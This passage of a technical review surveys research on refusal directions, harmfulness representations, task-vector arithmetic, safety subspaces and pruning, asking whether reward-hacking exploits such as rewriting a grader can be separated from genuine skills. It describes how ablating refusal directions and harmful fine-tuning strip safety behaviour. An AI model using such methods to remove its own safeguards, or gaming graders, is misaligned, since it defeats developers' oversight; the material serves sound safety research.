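If the two means are (2, 5, 1) and (2, 1, 1), the difference is (0, 4, 0). The subtraction cancels what the two sets share and keeps every systematic difference, including irrelevant ones. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that the harmful prompts in one popular collection all end in a full stop, while the harmless prompts in another mostly don't. A classifier could separate these two groups of prompts almost perfectly by punctuation alone.

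The calculation gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. Arditi and colleagues used another 32 prompts of each kind to pick the candidate that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behavior least. They intervened on the hidden states and showed that refusal depended causally on the chosen direction in all 13 models.

Arditi and colleagues also measured how removing the refusal direction affected benchmark scores. Averaged across the largest model in each family, scores changed by −0.4 points on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), zero on ARC (science questions) and +0.3 on GSM8K (school math problems). Only TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies come close to topics that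 models refuse to discuss.

### What the low capability cost leaves out

If refusal and math relied on the same direction, removing it should make the model worse at math. The scores hardly changed, so it is reasonable to conclude that refusal and capability are separable for a finished model and these benchmarks.

But the selection step had already favored candidates with few side effects, so the result shows only that such a direction exists, not that a typical difference of means is one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that for many models, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family, most candidates had side effects too large to be usable. They used gradient descent to search directly for directions that control refusal but leave answers to harmless prompts unchanged. Across seven models, this reduced the average drop in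 TruthfulQA score from 5.6 points to 3.1, so a good part of the original drop was due to an imprecise estimate of the direction. An imprecise estimate of an exploit direction can likewise make the exploit look more entangled with a skill than it is.

Refusal also differs from exploits in when a model learns it. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared 18 base models with their chat versions. Harmfulness could already be decoded from the base models' hidden states, but strong refusal signals in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, appeared only after post-training. Models therefore learn refusal after they have most of their skills, so one might expect removing it to leave those skills intact. In reward hacking, the same update can teach both the task and the exploit, so the limited damage from removing refusal is weak evidence about how much damage removing an exploit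 would do.

### Cones and representational independence

Wollschläger and colleagues' main correction is that a model has many refusal directions. They looked for cones, which they define by choosing perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, bₙ and taking every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With two basis vectors, this is a quarter of a plane. In a refusal cone, every such combination controls refusal. The researchers tested 256 random directions from each cone and found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions lost much of their effect as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened sooner in smaller models.

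Two research groups could therefore each find a valid refusal direction in the same model, and the two directions could have a cosine of zero. A task update could also have a cosine of zero with the published refusal direction and still align exactly with another direction in the cone.

A zero cosine doesn't guarantee independence either. Deleting a direction v from a hidden state leaves the component along a perpendicular direction r unchanged at that layer, but can change it at later layers, because they can mix the two components. Suppose a hidden state has a component of 2 along v and 1 along r, and the next layer adds the v component to the r component. The r component becomes 3, but if v is deleted first, it stays at 1.

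Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in real models. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction and measured how strongly each was present in the hidden states at the last token of 128 harmful instructions. Deleting either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer in a chosen set,

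cos(x, λ) = cos(x without μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x without λ, μ),

where x is the normal hidden state and "x without μ" is the hidden state that results when researchers delete μ at that layer and all earlier ones. A cosine of zero is a fact about two vectors, whereas representational independence also depends on the network's computation and on the prompts. A clearly nonzero cosine usually rules independence out, because deleting one vector then removes part of the other. So a cosine near zero is roughly necessary for independence but far from sufficient.

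Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether independent refusal directions exist by adding a penalty for mutual influence to their search. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, they found a direction that still controlled refusal, although it and the difference of means barely affected each other. Repeating the search produced more directions, each independent of all the earlier ones. The later ones were weaker but still affected refusal much more than random vectors did. In the same model, the combined effect grew with each added direction, and four or more together had a larger effect than the difference of means. Combining differences of means from several layers brought no such gain. This is good evidence that refusal has several partly separate mechanisms, although the search used the same target responses for every direction and enforced independence only at one token position.

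Distinct directions can also produce much the same behavior. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a request is underspecified or beyond the model's abilities. Judged by their cosines, the directions were distinct and clustered by category. Yet steering along any of them produced the same trade-off, in which the model refused more of the harmful requests but also more of the harmless ones.

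### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Arditi and colleagues warned that their refusal direction might instead represent "harm" or "danger", since harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in both respects. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the instruction, the hidden states of accepted harmful requests resembled those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens, they resembled those of other accepted requests. A difference of means therefore gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second.

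Zhao and colleagues reported a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. This is small but probably more than chance, since cosines between the refusal direction and random vectors stayed below 0.05 in magnitude in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026).

An intervention gave stronger evidence than the cosine. Zhao and colleagues followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless instruction, the right answer is "No", which is also a common way to begin a refusal. Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Without the added question, pushing along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so a stronger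 harmfulness signal can still lead to refusal even though the two directions are almost perpendicular.

*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) is compatible with the earlier result, although the two appear to conflict. It tested a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on inputs that are harmful in combination. Several directions separated the harmful inputs from benign ones with an AUC of at least 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but deleting them did not stop the model from refusing. Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to cause refusal, and deleting it tests whether it is necessary. A direction can therefore distinguish harmful inputs from benign ones, and even trigger refusal when added, without the model normally depending on it to refuse.

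The angle between harmfulness and refusal also varies with the method and the layer. Llorente-Saguer measured an angle of about 73 degrees (a cosine of about 0.3) in four small chat models, taking one direction from the maximum of each hidden-state entry over the prompt's tokens and the other from the last token alone. Both directions still detected harmful prompts well under either method. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the cosine between harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B peaked around layer 12 and was lowest in layers 20 to 28. A published cosine is hard to interpret without the layer, the token position and the extraction method.

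Training can also change the cosine between the harm-recognition and refusal directions. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to activate both directions together on harmful inputs and neither on harmless ones. The cosine, initially low, rose in the trained layers, and the average success rate of four jailbreak methods fell from 43% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 63% to 13% on Qwen-2.5-7B. Average scores on five capability benchmarks stayed within half a point. However, fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid the protection. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the same narrow intervention that preserved capability.

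### How the direction moves during fine-tuning

A direction estimated before training may no longer fit the model afterward. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions. The direction that distinguishes true from false statements stayed very similar, but the cosine similarity between the base and post-trained models' refusal directions was very low. Adding its own refusal direction made the final Llama-3.1-8B chat model refuse 100% of harmless requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. But the base model's direction made an intermediate version, which had received only supervised fine-tuning, refuse 85% of harmless requests, even though the cosine similarity was again very low. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests to begin with, so its "refusal direction" may mostly have reflected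 something else.

Harmfulness directions usually move less. Llorente-Saguer estimated one in each base model and used it to detect harmful prompts in the chat version, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts by mistake:

| Model family | Cosine between base and chat directions | Harmful prompts detected with the base direction | With the chat model's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
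| Qwen3.5 | 0.96 | 82% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.95 | 60% | 64% |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.78 | 75% | 83% |
| Gemma-3 | 0.29 | 18% | 75% |

After post-training, harmfulness was as readable in Gemma-3's activations as in the other families', but along a different direction than before. A monitor built on the old direction would have missed most of the harmful prompts. Some measured movement can also be noise. When *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) re-estimated refusal directions from resampled prompts, the cosines between estimates were mostly above 0.9, but they were only 0.7 to 0.8 in some layers of post-trained Qwen3-8B models. In those layers, a drop to 0.75 would be weak evidence that the direction had moved.

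Training on harmless data can also move the refusal direction. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned three chat models on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue. The refusal direction drifted in all three, most sharply in the first of ten epochs. In Llama 2, reasoning accuracy rose from 42% to 66% and the attack success rate from 6% to 61%.

To test whether the drift caused the damage, Du, Fan and colleagues penalized changes in the hidden states' components along the original refusal direction. A mild penalty cut the attack success rate in Llama 2 to 29% and left reasoning accuracy at 66%. A strong penalty throughout training made the model even safer but reduced its reasoning gains. Applying the strong penalty only in the early epochs preserved those gains and cut the attack success rate to 20%. Most of the drift was therefore not needed for the new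 skill. The mild penalty helped Llama 3 much less, lowering its attack success rate only from 71% to 63%.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tracked a refusal cone while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples. They measured interference as the length of the part of a hidden-state update inside the refusal subspace, divided by the length of the whole update. Interference, drift of the cone and compliance with harmful requests rose together. The training data taught the model to comply, so this result is of limited use for separating a skill from a behavior.

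Drift in the refusal direction no longer predicts safety well when training includes examples of refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions in turn. Some runs mixed in examples of refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones. Others used the same prompts only to keep the model's output probabilities close to the original's. On Mistral, the first method rotated the refusal direction more, yet it lowered harmful compliance by 51 points from the original model's level, compared with 5 points for the second. Part of this drop came from indiscriminate refusal, since refusals of difficult but benign requests rose by 53 points, compared with 5 for the second method. After Llama was trained with the first method, deleting the refusal direction measured in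 the trained model left most of its refusal behavior intact. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado conclude that preserving the original direction is not a reliable proxy for safe behavior.

### What a clean exploit direction would establish

A difference of means can show that a model represents an exploit in a readable way, as Wu and Tang's shortcut direction does for a tendency toward illegitimate solutions. It can't show that training on the task leaves the exploit alone, because the calculation uses only a frozen model. For a layer with input h, the weight update ΔW from training on the task changes the output's component along an exploit direction u by

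uᵀΔWh.

Extracting u does not involve ΔW, so we can't infer the size of this term from u, even if u separates honest from dishonest solutions perfectly. The term could also be zero at one layer while the exploit grows through another direction or a later layer, as the results on cones and perpendicular directions suggest.

Researchers could run a more direct test, based on Du, Fan and colleagues' penalty experiment, by holding the model's expression of the exploit direction roughly constant during reward training and checking whether the task skill still improves. They would also need to count exploits in the model's solutions, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results show that a behavior can persist without the direction that researchers originally found for it.

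## Safety and capability in weight updates

A weight update, unlike an activation direction, records what a training run changed. If a skill and an unwanted behavior produced updates in different directions, researchers could subtract the behavior's update and keep the skill's. They tried this first with ordinary tasks and later with safety. Two recent studies on safety reached conclusions that seem incompatible.

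### Adding and subtracting task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed editing models by adding and subtracting task vectors. With pretrained weights θ₀ and a task vector τ, the edited model has weights

θ₀ + λτ,

where λ is a scaling factor chosen on held-out data. With λ = 1 this is just the fine-tuned model. Adding the vectors for two tasks should give a model that can do both, and a negative λ should make the model worse at a task.

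Both operations worked. On eight image-recognition tasks, such as reading traffic signs and classifying satellite photographs, adding the vectors for two tasks to the image model CLIP kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models. Adding all eight kept 91.2%. Nadaf points out that one model trained jointly on all eight tasks kept 99.4%, so adding more vectors loses more accuracy.

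To test subtraction, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting vector of weight changes from the original model's weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, rose slightly, from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither number. Training the model directly to make toxic text less likely eliminated toxic outputs, but it raised perplexity above ten billion, leaving the model unable to predict ordinary text.

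Subtraction reduced general performance more in image models. In the largest CLIP model, it cut average accuracy on the tasks to be forgotten from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9%, but it lowered accuracy on the target tasks only to 60.9%. The ImageNet loss may therefore come from moving the weights that far in any direction, rather than from skills that the tasks share with ImageNet. The loss was also small partly because the researchers chose λ to keep at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy.

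Ilharco and colleagues found that most cosines between the task vectors were close to zero. The largest were between clearly related tasks, such as two that use satellite images or three that involve recognizing digits. They speculated that this near-orthogonality explains why task vectors can be added with little interference but, as Nadaf notes, they did not test this.

### Whether low cosine explains successful addition

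Later tests of the conjecture disagree. *No Task Left Behind* (2025) found no correlation between how much of a task's improvement survived in a merged model and the cosine between that task's vector and the merged vector. The test is somewhat indirect, because Ilharco and colleagues had speculated about the cosines between pairs of task vectors. If all the task vectors are perpendicular to each other, the cosine between one of them and their sum depends only on its length relative to the sum's.

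*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this result with an experiment by Xiong and colleagues (2024), in which the merged model collapsed when they artificially raised the cosines between task vectors while holding each model's performance on its own task fixed. Both findings can be right, because a high cosine may ruin a merge even if small differences among low cosines don't predict which merges go well. The cosine over all the weights can also be low despite substantial overlap between the leading singular directions, where interference tends to concentrate.

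Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, gave an explanation that doesn't mention angles at all. They call a model weight-disentangled if each task vector changes the model's outputs only on that task's own inputs. For two tasks with separate sets of inputs D₁ and D₂, this means that

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) for x in D₁,

and likewise for D₂ with the other vector. On inputs that belong to neither task, the model behaves as it did before fine-tuning. The disentanglement error adds up, over the two tasks, the share of inputs on which the combined model's prediction differs from that of the model with only the relevant vector.

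This condition is equivalent to successful task arithmetic, so on its own it doesn't explain why task arithmetic works. It is useful because it places the explanation in the function the network computes, where it can be measured. In CLIP, the error was low near the pretrained weights, grew as the vectors were scaled up, and was lower in larger models. Pretraining was also essential. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained separate models from random weights, the models averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks, but adding the eight vectors together gave 5.5%, about the same as an untrained network.

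Weight disentanglement in this sense can't separate exploits from correct solutions, because the definition requires the tasks to have separate inputs. Math problems and requests for harmful instructions are different prompts, so one update could in principle affect only the first and another only the second. But a correct solution and a rewritten grader are both responses to the same programming problem, so no update can confine the exploit to inputs that the task doesn't use.

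Angles do come back in if the updates are small enough for a linear approximation. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, show that adding τ₂ then leaves the first task alone if

τ₂·J(x) = 0 for every x in D₁,

where J(x) is the gradient of the model's output with respect to its weights. The condition compares one task's update with the other task's gradients, whereas the usual cosine compares two updates. A simple example shows the difference. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, so that an update to it is a pair of numbers. The updates (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. But if a task's inputs always have the form (h, 0), each update changes the output by h, and adding the second doubles the effect of the first. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) makes the same point in general form.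 What matters is orthogonality under a metric that depends on the data, and ordinary orthogonality between weights is a special case.

Liu, Yin and colleagues regard orthogonal weights as a by-product of a network using different internal features for different tasks, not as a direct cause of disentanglement. They still encouraged orthogonality, using a training penalty that pushes the columns of each weight update to be perpendicular to one another and of length 1. The penalty made the task vectors more orthogonal. After eight of them were added to the largest CLIP model, accuracy was 88.2% with the penalty and 84.1% without it. Since the penalty also controls the size of the updates, the improvement can't be attributed to the angles alone.

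Interference between the same two vectors can depend on the prompt. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) combined a code vector with either a safety vector or a math vector in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, after equalizing their lengths. The safety vector interfered about six points more than the math vector on code prompts, but there was no difference on math prompts. The cosine between two updates is a single number, so it can't show how interference varies with the prompt.

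### Looking for a safety subspace

Several defenses against harmful fine-tuning assume that safety training changes a model along a small set of directions, and that later training could either avoid those directions or be confined to them. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They first computed the alignment update by subtracting the base model's weights from those of the released chat model. They then fine-tuned the chat model separately on 20,000 math problems from MetaMathQA to get a useful update, and on 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails to get a harmful one.

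For each weight matrix, they took the leading singular directions of the alignment update as a candidate safety subspace. If P is the projection onto that subspace and Δ is a later update, the two models to compare are

W_aligned + PΔ and W_aligned + (I − P)Δ.

The first keeps only the part of the new learning that lies inside the candidate subspace, and the second removes that part. The subspace ranged in size from 1% to 99% of the available directions. The controls were random selections from the alignment update's singular directions, and directions computed from a random matrix.

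For both the useful and harmful updates, the share of the update's energy inside the subspace rose in proportion to the subspace's size, and was about the same for the alignment directions as for the random ones. Yet the alignment directions had a larger effect on behavior than the random ones. The table gives results for keeping either the top quarter of the alignment update's directions or a quarter from a random matrix. Math accuracy is measured on GSM8K, and harmfulness is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of answers to harmful requests.

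| Model | Math accuracy, before → after full fine-tuning | Top quarter | Random quarter | Harmfulness, before → after full fine-tuning | Top quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 21% | 17% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
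| Llama-2 7B | 20% → 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |

In the two smallest models, the top quarter of directions produced about twice as much math learning as the random quarter, and at least twice as much harmful learning. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model's behavior is generally sensitive to these directions, whatever the training data teach. The evidence is weaker in the three larger models, where the top directions still clearly amplified harmful learning but math accuracy was within a point of the random control. Fine-tuning had raised those models' math accuracy by only 7 to 11 points, so a real difference would be hard to see.

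In a more realistic test, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a dataset that was 80% math and 20% harmful answers, then removed the top alignment directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness and math accuracy fell together, whereas harmfulness should have fallen much faster if harmful learning were concentrated in those directions. Removing random directions worked better, because it reduced harmfulness at about the same rate with less loss of math accuracy.

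By the same logic, keeping only the top directions might preserve somewhat more of the math gain than of the added harm. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full mixed update raised math accuracy from 47% to 60% and harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.16. With only the top quarter of directions kept, the tabulated results are 53% and 1.65, or nearly half of the math gain and about a sixth of the added harm. But the pattern reversed in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where about a seventh of the math gain and more than a third of the added harm remained. The results also don't include a comparison with simply shrinking the whole update.

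Changes in general ability don't explain these results. In the two Qwen models that Ponkshe and colleagues checked, scores on the MMLU knowledge test stayed within about a point across all the projections, and the models refused no more than 6% of harmless prompts. The findings also held for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that they trained for safety with a different method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. Projecting one layer at a time also didn't reveal any layer where safety and math could be separated.

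### Which updates overlap most

A safety subspace might lie outside the leading directions of the alignment update, so Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates directly, using the subspace overlap defined earlier. Alignment and harmful fine-tuning push safety in opposite directions, but the overlap score ignores sign, so their updates should overlap highly if they share a safety subspace.

Every pair of updates overlapped more than random subspaces would, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the pair that overlapped most in any layer of any model. On average over the layers they highlight, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. When they replaced the alignment update with a safety update, made by fine-tuning a base model only on safe answers, the safety and useful updates overlapped most, and much more than the safety and harmful updates did.

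This is good evidence against a shared subspace that dominates both safety training and its reversal. It is less informative about why math and harmful fine-tuning overlap, because the only baseline was random. Both runs started from the same model, used the same optimizer and learning rate, and taught the model to answer questions, which could account for some of the overlap.

The results for activations were similar. Ponkshe and colleagues recorded hidden states for 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of math problems and two of harmful prompts. The leading subspaces for the two harmful datasets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the subspace for math.

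This is compatible with the refusal directions found by Arditi and colleagues, because the two methods identify different kinds of direction. The leading singular directions of a set of activations are those along which the activations are largest, and these may not distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. For example, if the hidden states are (10, 1) and (−10, 1) for harmful prompts, and (10, −1) and (−10, −1) for harmless prompts, the leading direction is (1, 0) for both sets. Their rank-1 overlap is therefore exactly 1, although the second coordinate separates them perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist and can control refusal in a given model. They dispute the further assumption that the directions form a stable, safety-specific subspace that someone could edit without affecting what the model learns.

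### What the failed projections rule out

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that "safety alignment is not linearly separable in LLMs." Their experiments support the narrower claim that projections built from the largest components of an alignment or safety update don't separate harmful learning from math learning in models of the size they tested.

The choice of basis can make separable updates look entangled. Suppose a useful update is (1, 1) and a harmful one is (1, −1). They are perpendicular, so projecting onto (1, 1) would keep all of the first and none of the second. But if the candidate safety direction is (1, 0), projecting onto it keeps half of the squared length of each update, and so does removing it. An experimenter who tried every strength of that projection would see usefulness and harmfulness rise and fall together and might conclude that they were inseparable.

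Singular directions are ordered by how much the weights changed along them, and a direction with a large change does not necessarily distinguish harm from math well. Researchers would need examples of both to find a direction that does. Ponkshe and colleagues had such examples, but used them to produce the updates they tested, not to choose the projection. Their projections also act only on a layer's outputs. If harmful and useful learning change the same output directions in response to different inputs, as weight disentanglement would suggest, projecting the outputs cannot separate them, but projecting the inputs might.

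### Pruning weights selected by their effects

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, used examples of both harmful answers and ordinary tasks to decide which weights to remove. They identified individual weights that contributed to harmful answers, left unchanged those that were also important for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero. The main experiments used Llama and Qwen chat models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

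Orgad and colleagues removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model. A pruned model might produce fewer harmful answers because it refuses more, so they also measured harmfulness with refusal disabled. With the loss on trivia questions limited to five percentage points, pruning reduced the harmfulness score by 82% in the Llama model, 95% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 91% in the larger one. The pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them.

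The effect depended on which weights they removed. Zeroing an equal number of random weights of similar size changed almost nothing. Weights found using one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced others, such as hate speech. But when Orgad and colleagues used the same method to target factual knowledge, trivia accuracy and the ability to produce harmful answers declined together. This control makes the main result more convincing, because the method doesn't find a separable set of weights for every behavior.

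Pruning had side effects that the trivia scores don't capture. Scores on most benchmarks changed little, but instruction following declined noticeably. The pruned Llama model refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered nearly all of them, but began to apologize in 73% of its responses. Protection also varied with the attack. On prompts padded with hundreds of examples of compliance, pruning reduced the Llama model's harmfulness by only 44%, and fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the pruned models' ability to produce harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues take this to mean that the pruned weights were needed to produce harmful answers but did not contain the underlying knowledge.

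They also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data makes a model misbehave much more widely. Before the harmful fine-tuning, they pruned weights identified from an earlier run on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. The pruned models showed substantially less misalignment on unrelated questions but still learned the narrow behavior. In most cases, pruning weights identified from one kind of advice also reduced the misalignment caused by another. Neither random pruning nor removing the weights for harmful answers had this effect.

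This is a cleaner separation than Nadaf achieved by projecting out a subspace of the hidden states, which eliminated the narrow behavior along with the broad misalignment. It is also closer to what developers would want for exploits, because the intervention came before training and let the model learn what the data directly taught. But the narrow behavior here was bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn a valuable skill while avoiding an exploit taught by the same data.

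### How both results can hold

Setting chosen weights to zero is also a linear projection. If we write all the weights as one vector, pruning projects it onto the subspace where the chosen coordinates are zero. The pruning results therefore contradict the literal claim that no linear subspace can separate harmful behavior from capability, but not the measurements behind it, because the two studies differ in several ways that affect the outcome.

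Scale may be the most important difference between the studies by Orgad and colleagues and by Ponkshe and colleagues. Orgad and colleagues compared Qwen chat models and found that harmful answers and utility were inseparable at 1.5 billion parameters, separable with a significant tradeoff at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 billion and 32 billion. Ponkshe and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion. The two groups agree on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which both studied. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found less interference between tasks in larger image models, which gives some independent support for an effect of scale.

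The interventions also differ greatly in precision. In a square weight matrix, the smallest projection that Ponkshe and colleagues tried covers 1% of the dimensions, at least a thousand times the share of weights that Orgad and colleagues set to zero. A few important weights scattered across a matrix may not align with any of its leading singular directions, so a projection large enough to include most of their effect could easily include a lot of ordinary learning too.

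The two groups also removed and measured different things. Ponkshe and colleagues filtered what a model had just learned from new data and measured harmfulness on plain requests, where a model can score well by refusing. Orgad and colleagues disabled an ability the model already had and measured what remained of it when the model could no longer refuse. A model could need a compact set of weights to write harmful answers while the weight changes that make it stop refusing are spread across the same directions as everything else it learns.

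For exploits, the most relevant finding may be that separability seems to depend on training. With refusal left in place and the same limit of five points of lost trivia accuracy, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92% in the Llama chat model but only 48% in its base version. Orgad and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at successive stages of training. With refusal disabled and a limit of ten points, pruning reduced harmfulness by 39% after supervised fine-tuning and by 94% after DPO. They suggest that training against harmful answers concentrates the ability to produce them in fewer, more distinct weights, but caution that isolating the cause would require a controlled experiment.

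If they are right, the weights behind harmful answers are unusually easy to isolate because developers had already trained these models extensively to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Reward training, by contrast, reinforces the exploits that emerge during it. The weights behind an exploit might therefore be no easier to isolate than those for harmful answers in a base model, or those for factual knowledge.

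## Benign fine-tuning that starts orthogonal to safety

Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo some of a model's safety training. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu et al., 2026) fine-tuned four chat models with LoRA on up to five kinds of ordinary data, including math, code and legal text. The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Training on math lowered the rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while training on code lowered it by 0.3 points in one Qwen model and 64.5 points in a small Llama model.

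A gradient comparison at the start of training may give no warning that benign fine-tuning will weaken safety. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured a cosine of only 0.02 between the gradient for harmless task data and the gradient for preserving safe behavior. By the single-step formula, objectives with so little overlap should hardly affect each other. However, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that low initial overlap is no protection, because training can curve toward the directions that matter for safety.

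### Sensitive directions and random updates

Springer and colleagues represent a safety skill by a set of prompts and ideal responses. The damage D is the drop in the average log-probability that the model gives to those responses. To find the parameter changes that cause the most damage, they use the Fisher information matrix,

F = E[s sᵀ], where s = ∇ log π(y|x).

Here π(y|x) is the model's probability of response y to prompt x, and the average runs over safety prompts and the model's own responses. For a unit vector v, the number vᵀFv is the mean squared rate at which the log-probabilities change as the parameters move along v. A small change Δ from the starting parameters causes damage of about

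D ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ.

The sensitive subspace is the span of the d eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues. It contains the directions in which a small movement changes the responses most, whereas the subspaces that Ponkshe and colleagues tested contained the directions of largest weight change.

If fine-tuning moved the parameters in a random direction, the step would almost always be nearly orthogonal to this subspace. With 100 sensitive directions and a billion parameters, only one ten-millionth of the step's squared length would lie in the subspace on average. In a model with n parameters, the expected damage from a random step of length η is η²/2n times the sum of F's eigenvalues, which is also tiny if only a few of them are large. Since fine-tuning on harmless data often does cause damage, the random-direction assumption must be wrong. According to Springer and colleagues, it fails because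 fine-tuning updates have structure and because the sensitive directions change as the parameters change.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

Write a for the task gradient, pointing toward improvement as before, and H for the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the parameters. If training follows a continuously, Ha is the acceleration of the parameters, which describes how the path speeds up and bends. Let P be the projection onto the sensitive subspace. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts, all evaluated at the starting model:

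1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to at most a small number ε.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The task gradient barely enters the sensitive subspace, so ‖Pa‖ ≤ ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The acceleration does enter it, so ‖F^(1/2)PHa‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

A two-parameter example shows how initial orthogonality and curvature coupling can occur together. The task objective is x + cxy, and the safety damage is ½λy². The task gradient is (1 + cy, cx). At the origin it equals (1, 0), which is perpendicular to the sensitive direction, y. As x grows, the term cxy makes increasing y useful for the task too, so the gradient starts to point partly along y. The acceleration at the origin is (0, c), entirely in the sensitive direction.

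### Why damage could grow with the fourth power of time

After training for a short time t, measured as the number of steps times the step size, the parameters have moved by

Δ = ta + ½t²Ha + terms of order t³.

With zero initial projection, the first term contributes nothing in the sensitive subspace. If γ is the length of PHa, the projection grows as ½γt². Damage is quadratic in the projection, with curvature of at least λ, so it is at least

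½λ(½γt²)² = λγ²t⁴/8.

The formal condition weights the acceleration by F^(1/2), so its γ already includes the effect of λ, and the corresponding expression is γ²t⁴/8.

In the example, c plays the role of γ. With c = 0.1 and λ = 8, the leading terms give:

| Training time | Movement along x | Movement along y | Safety damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 2.56 |

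Doubling the training time doubles the task movement, quadruples the drift and multiplies the damage by 16. If the task gradient had pointed partly into the sensitive subspace from the start, the drift would have grown in proportion to t, and doubling the time would only have quadrupled the damage. Under a fourth-power law, the model would appear safe for a long time and then seem to fail suddenly, so a safety test early in the run would be a poor predictor of safety at the end.

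### How far the proof goes

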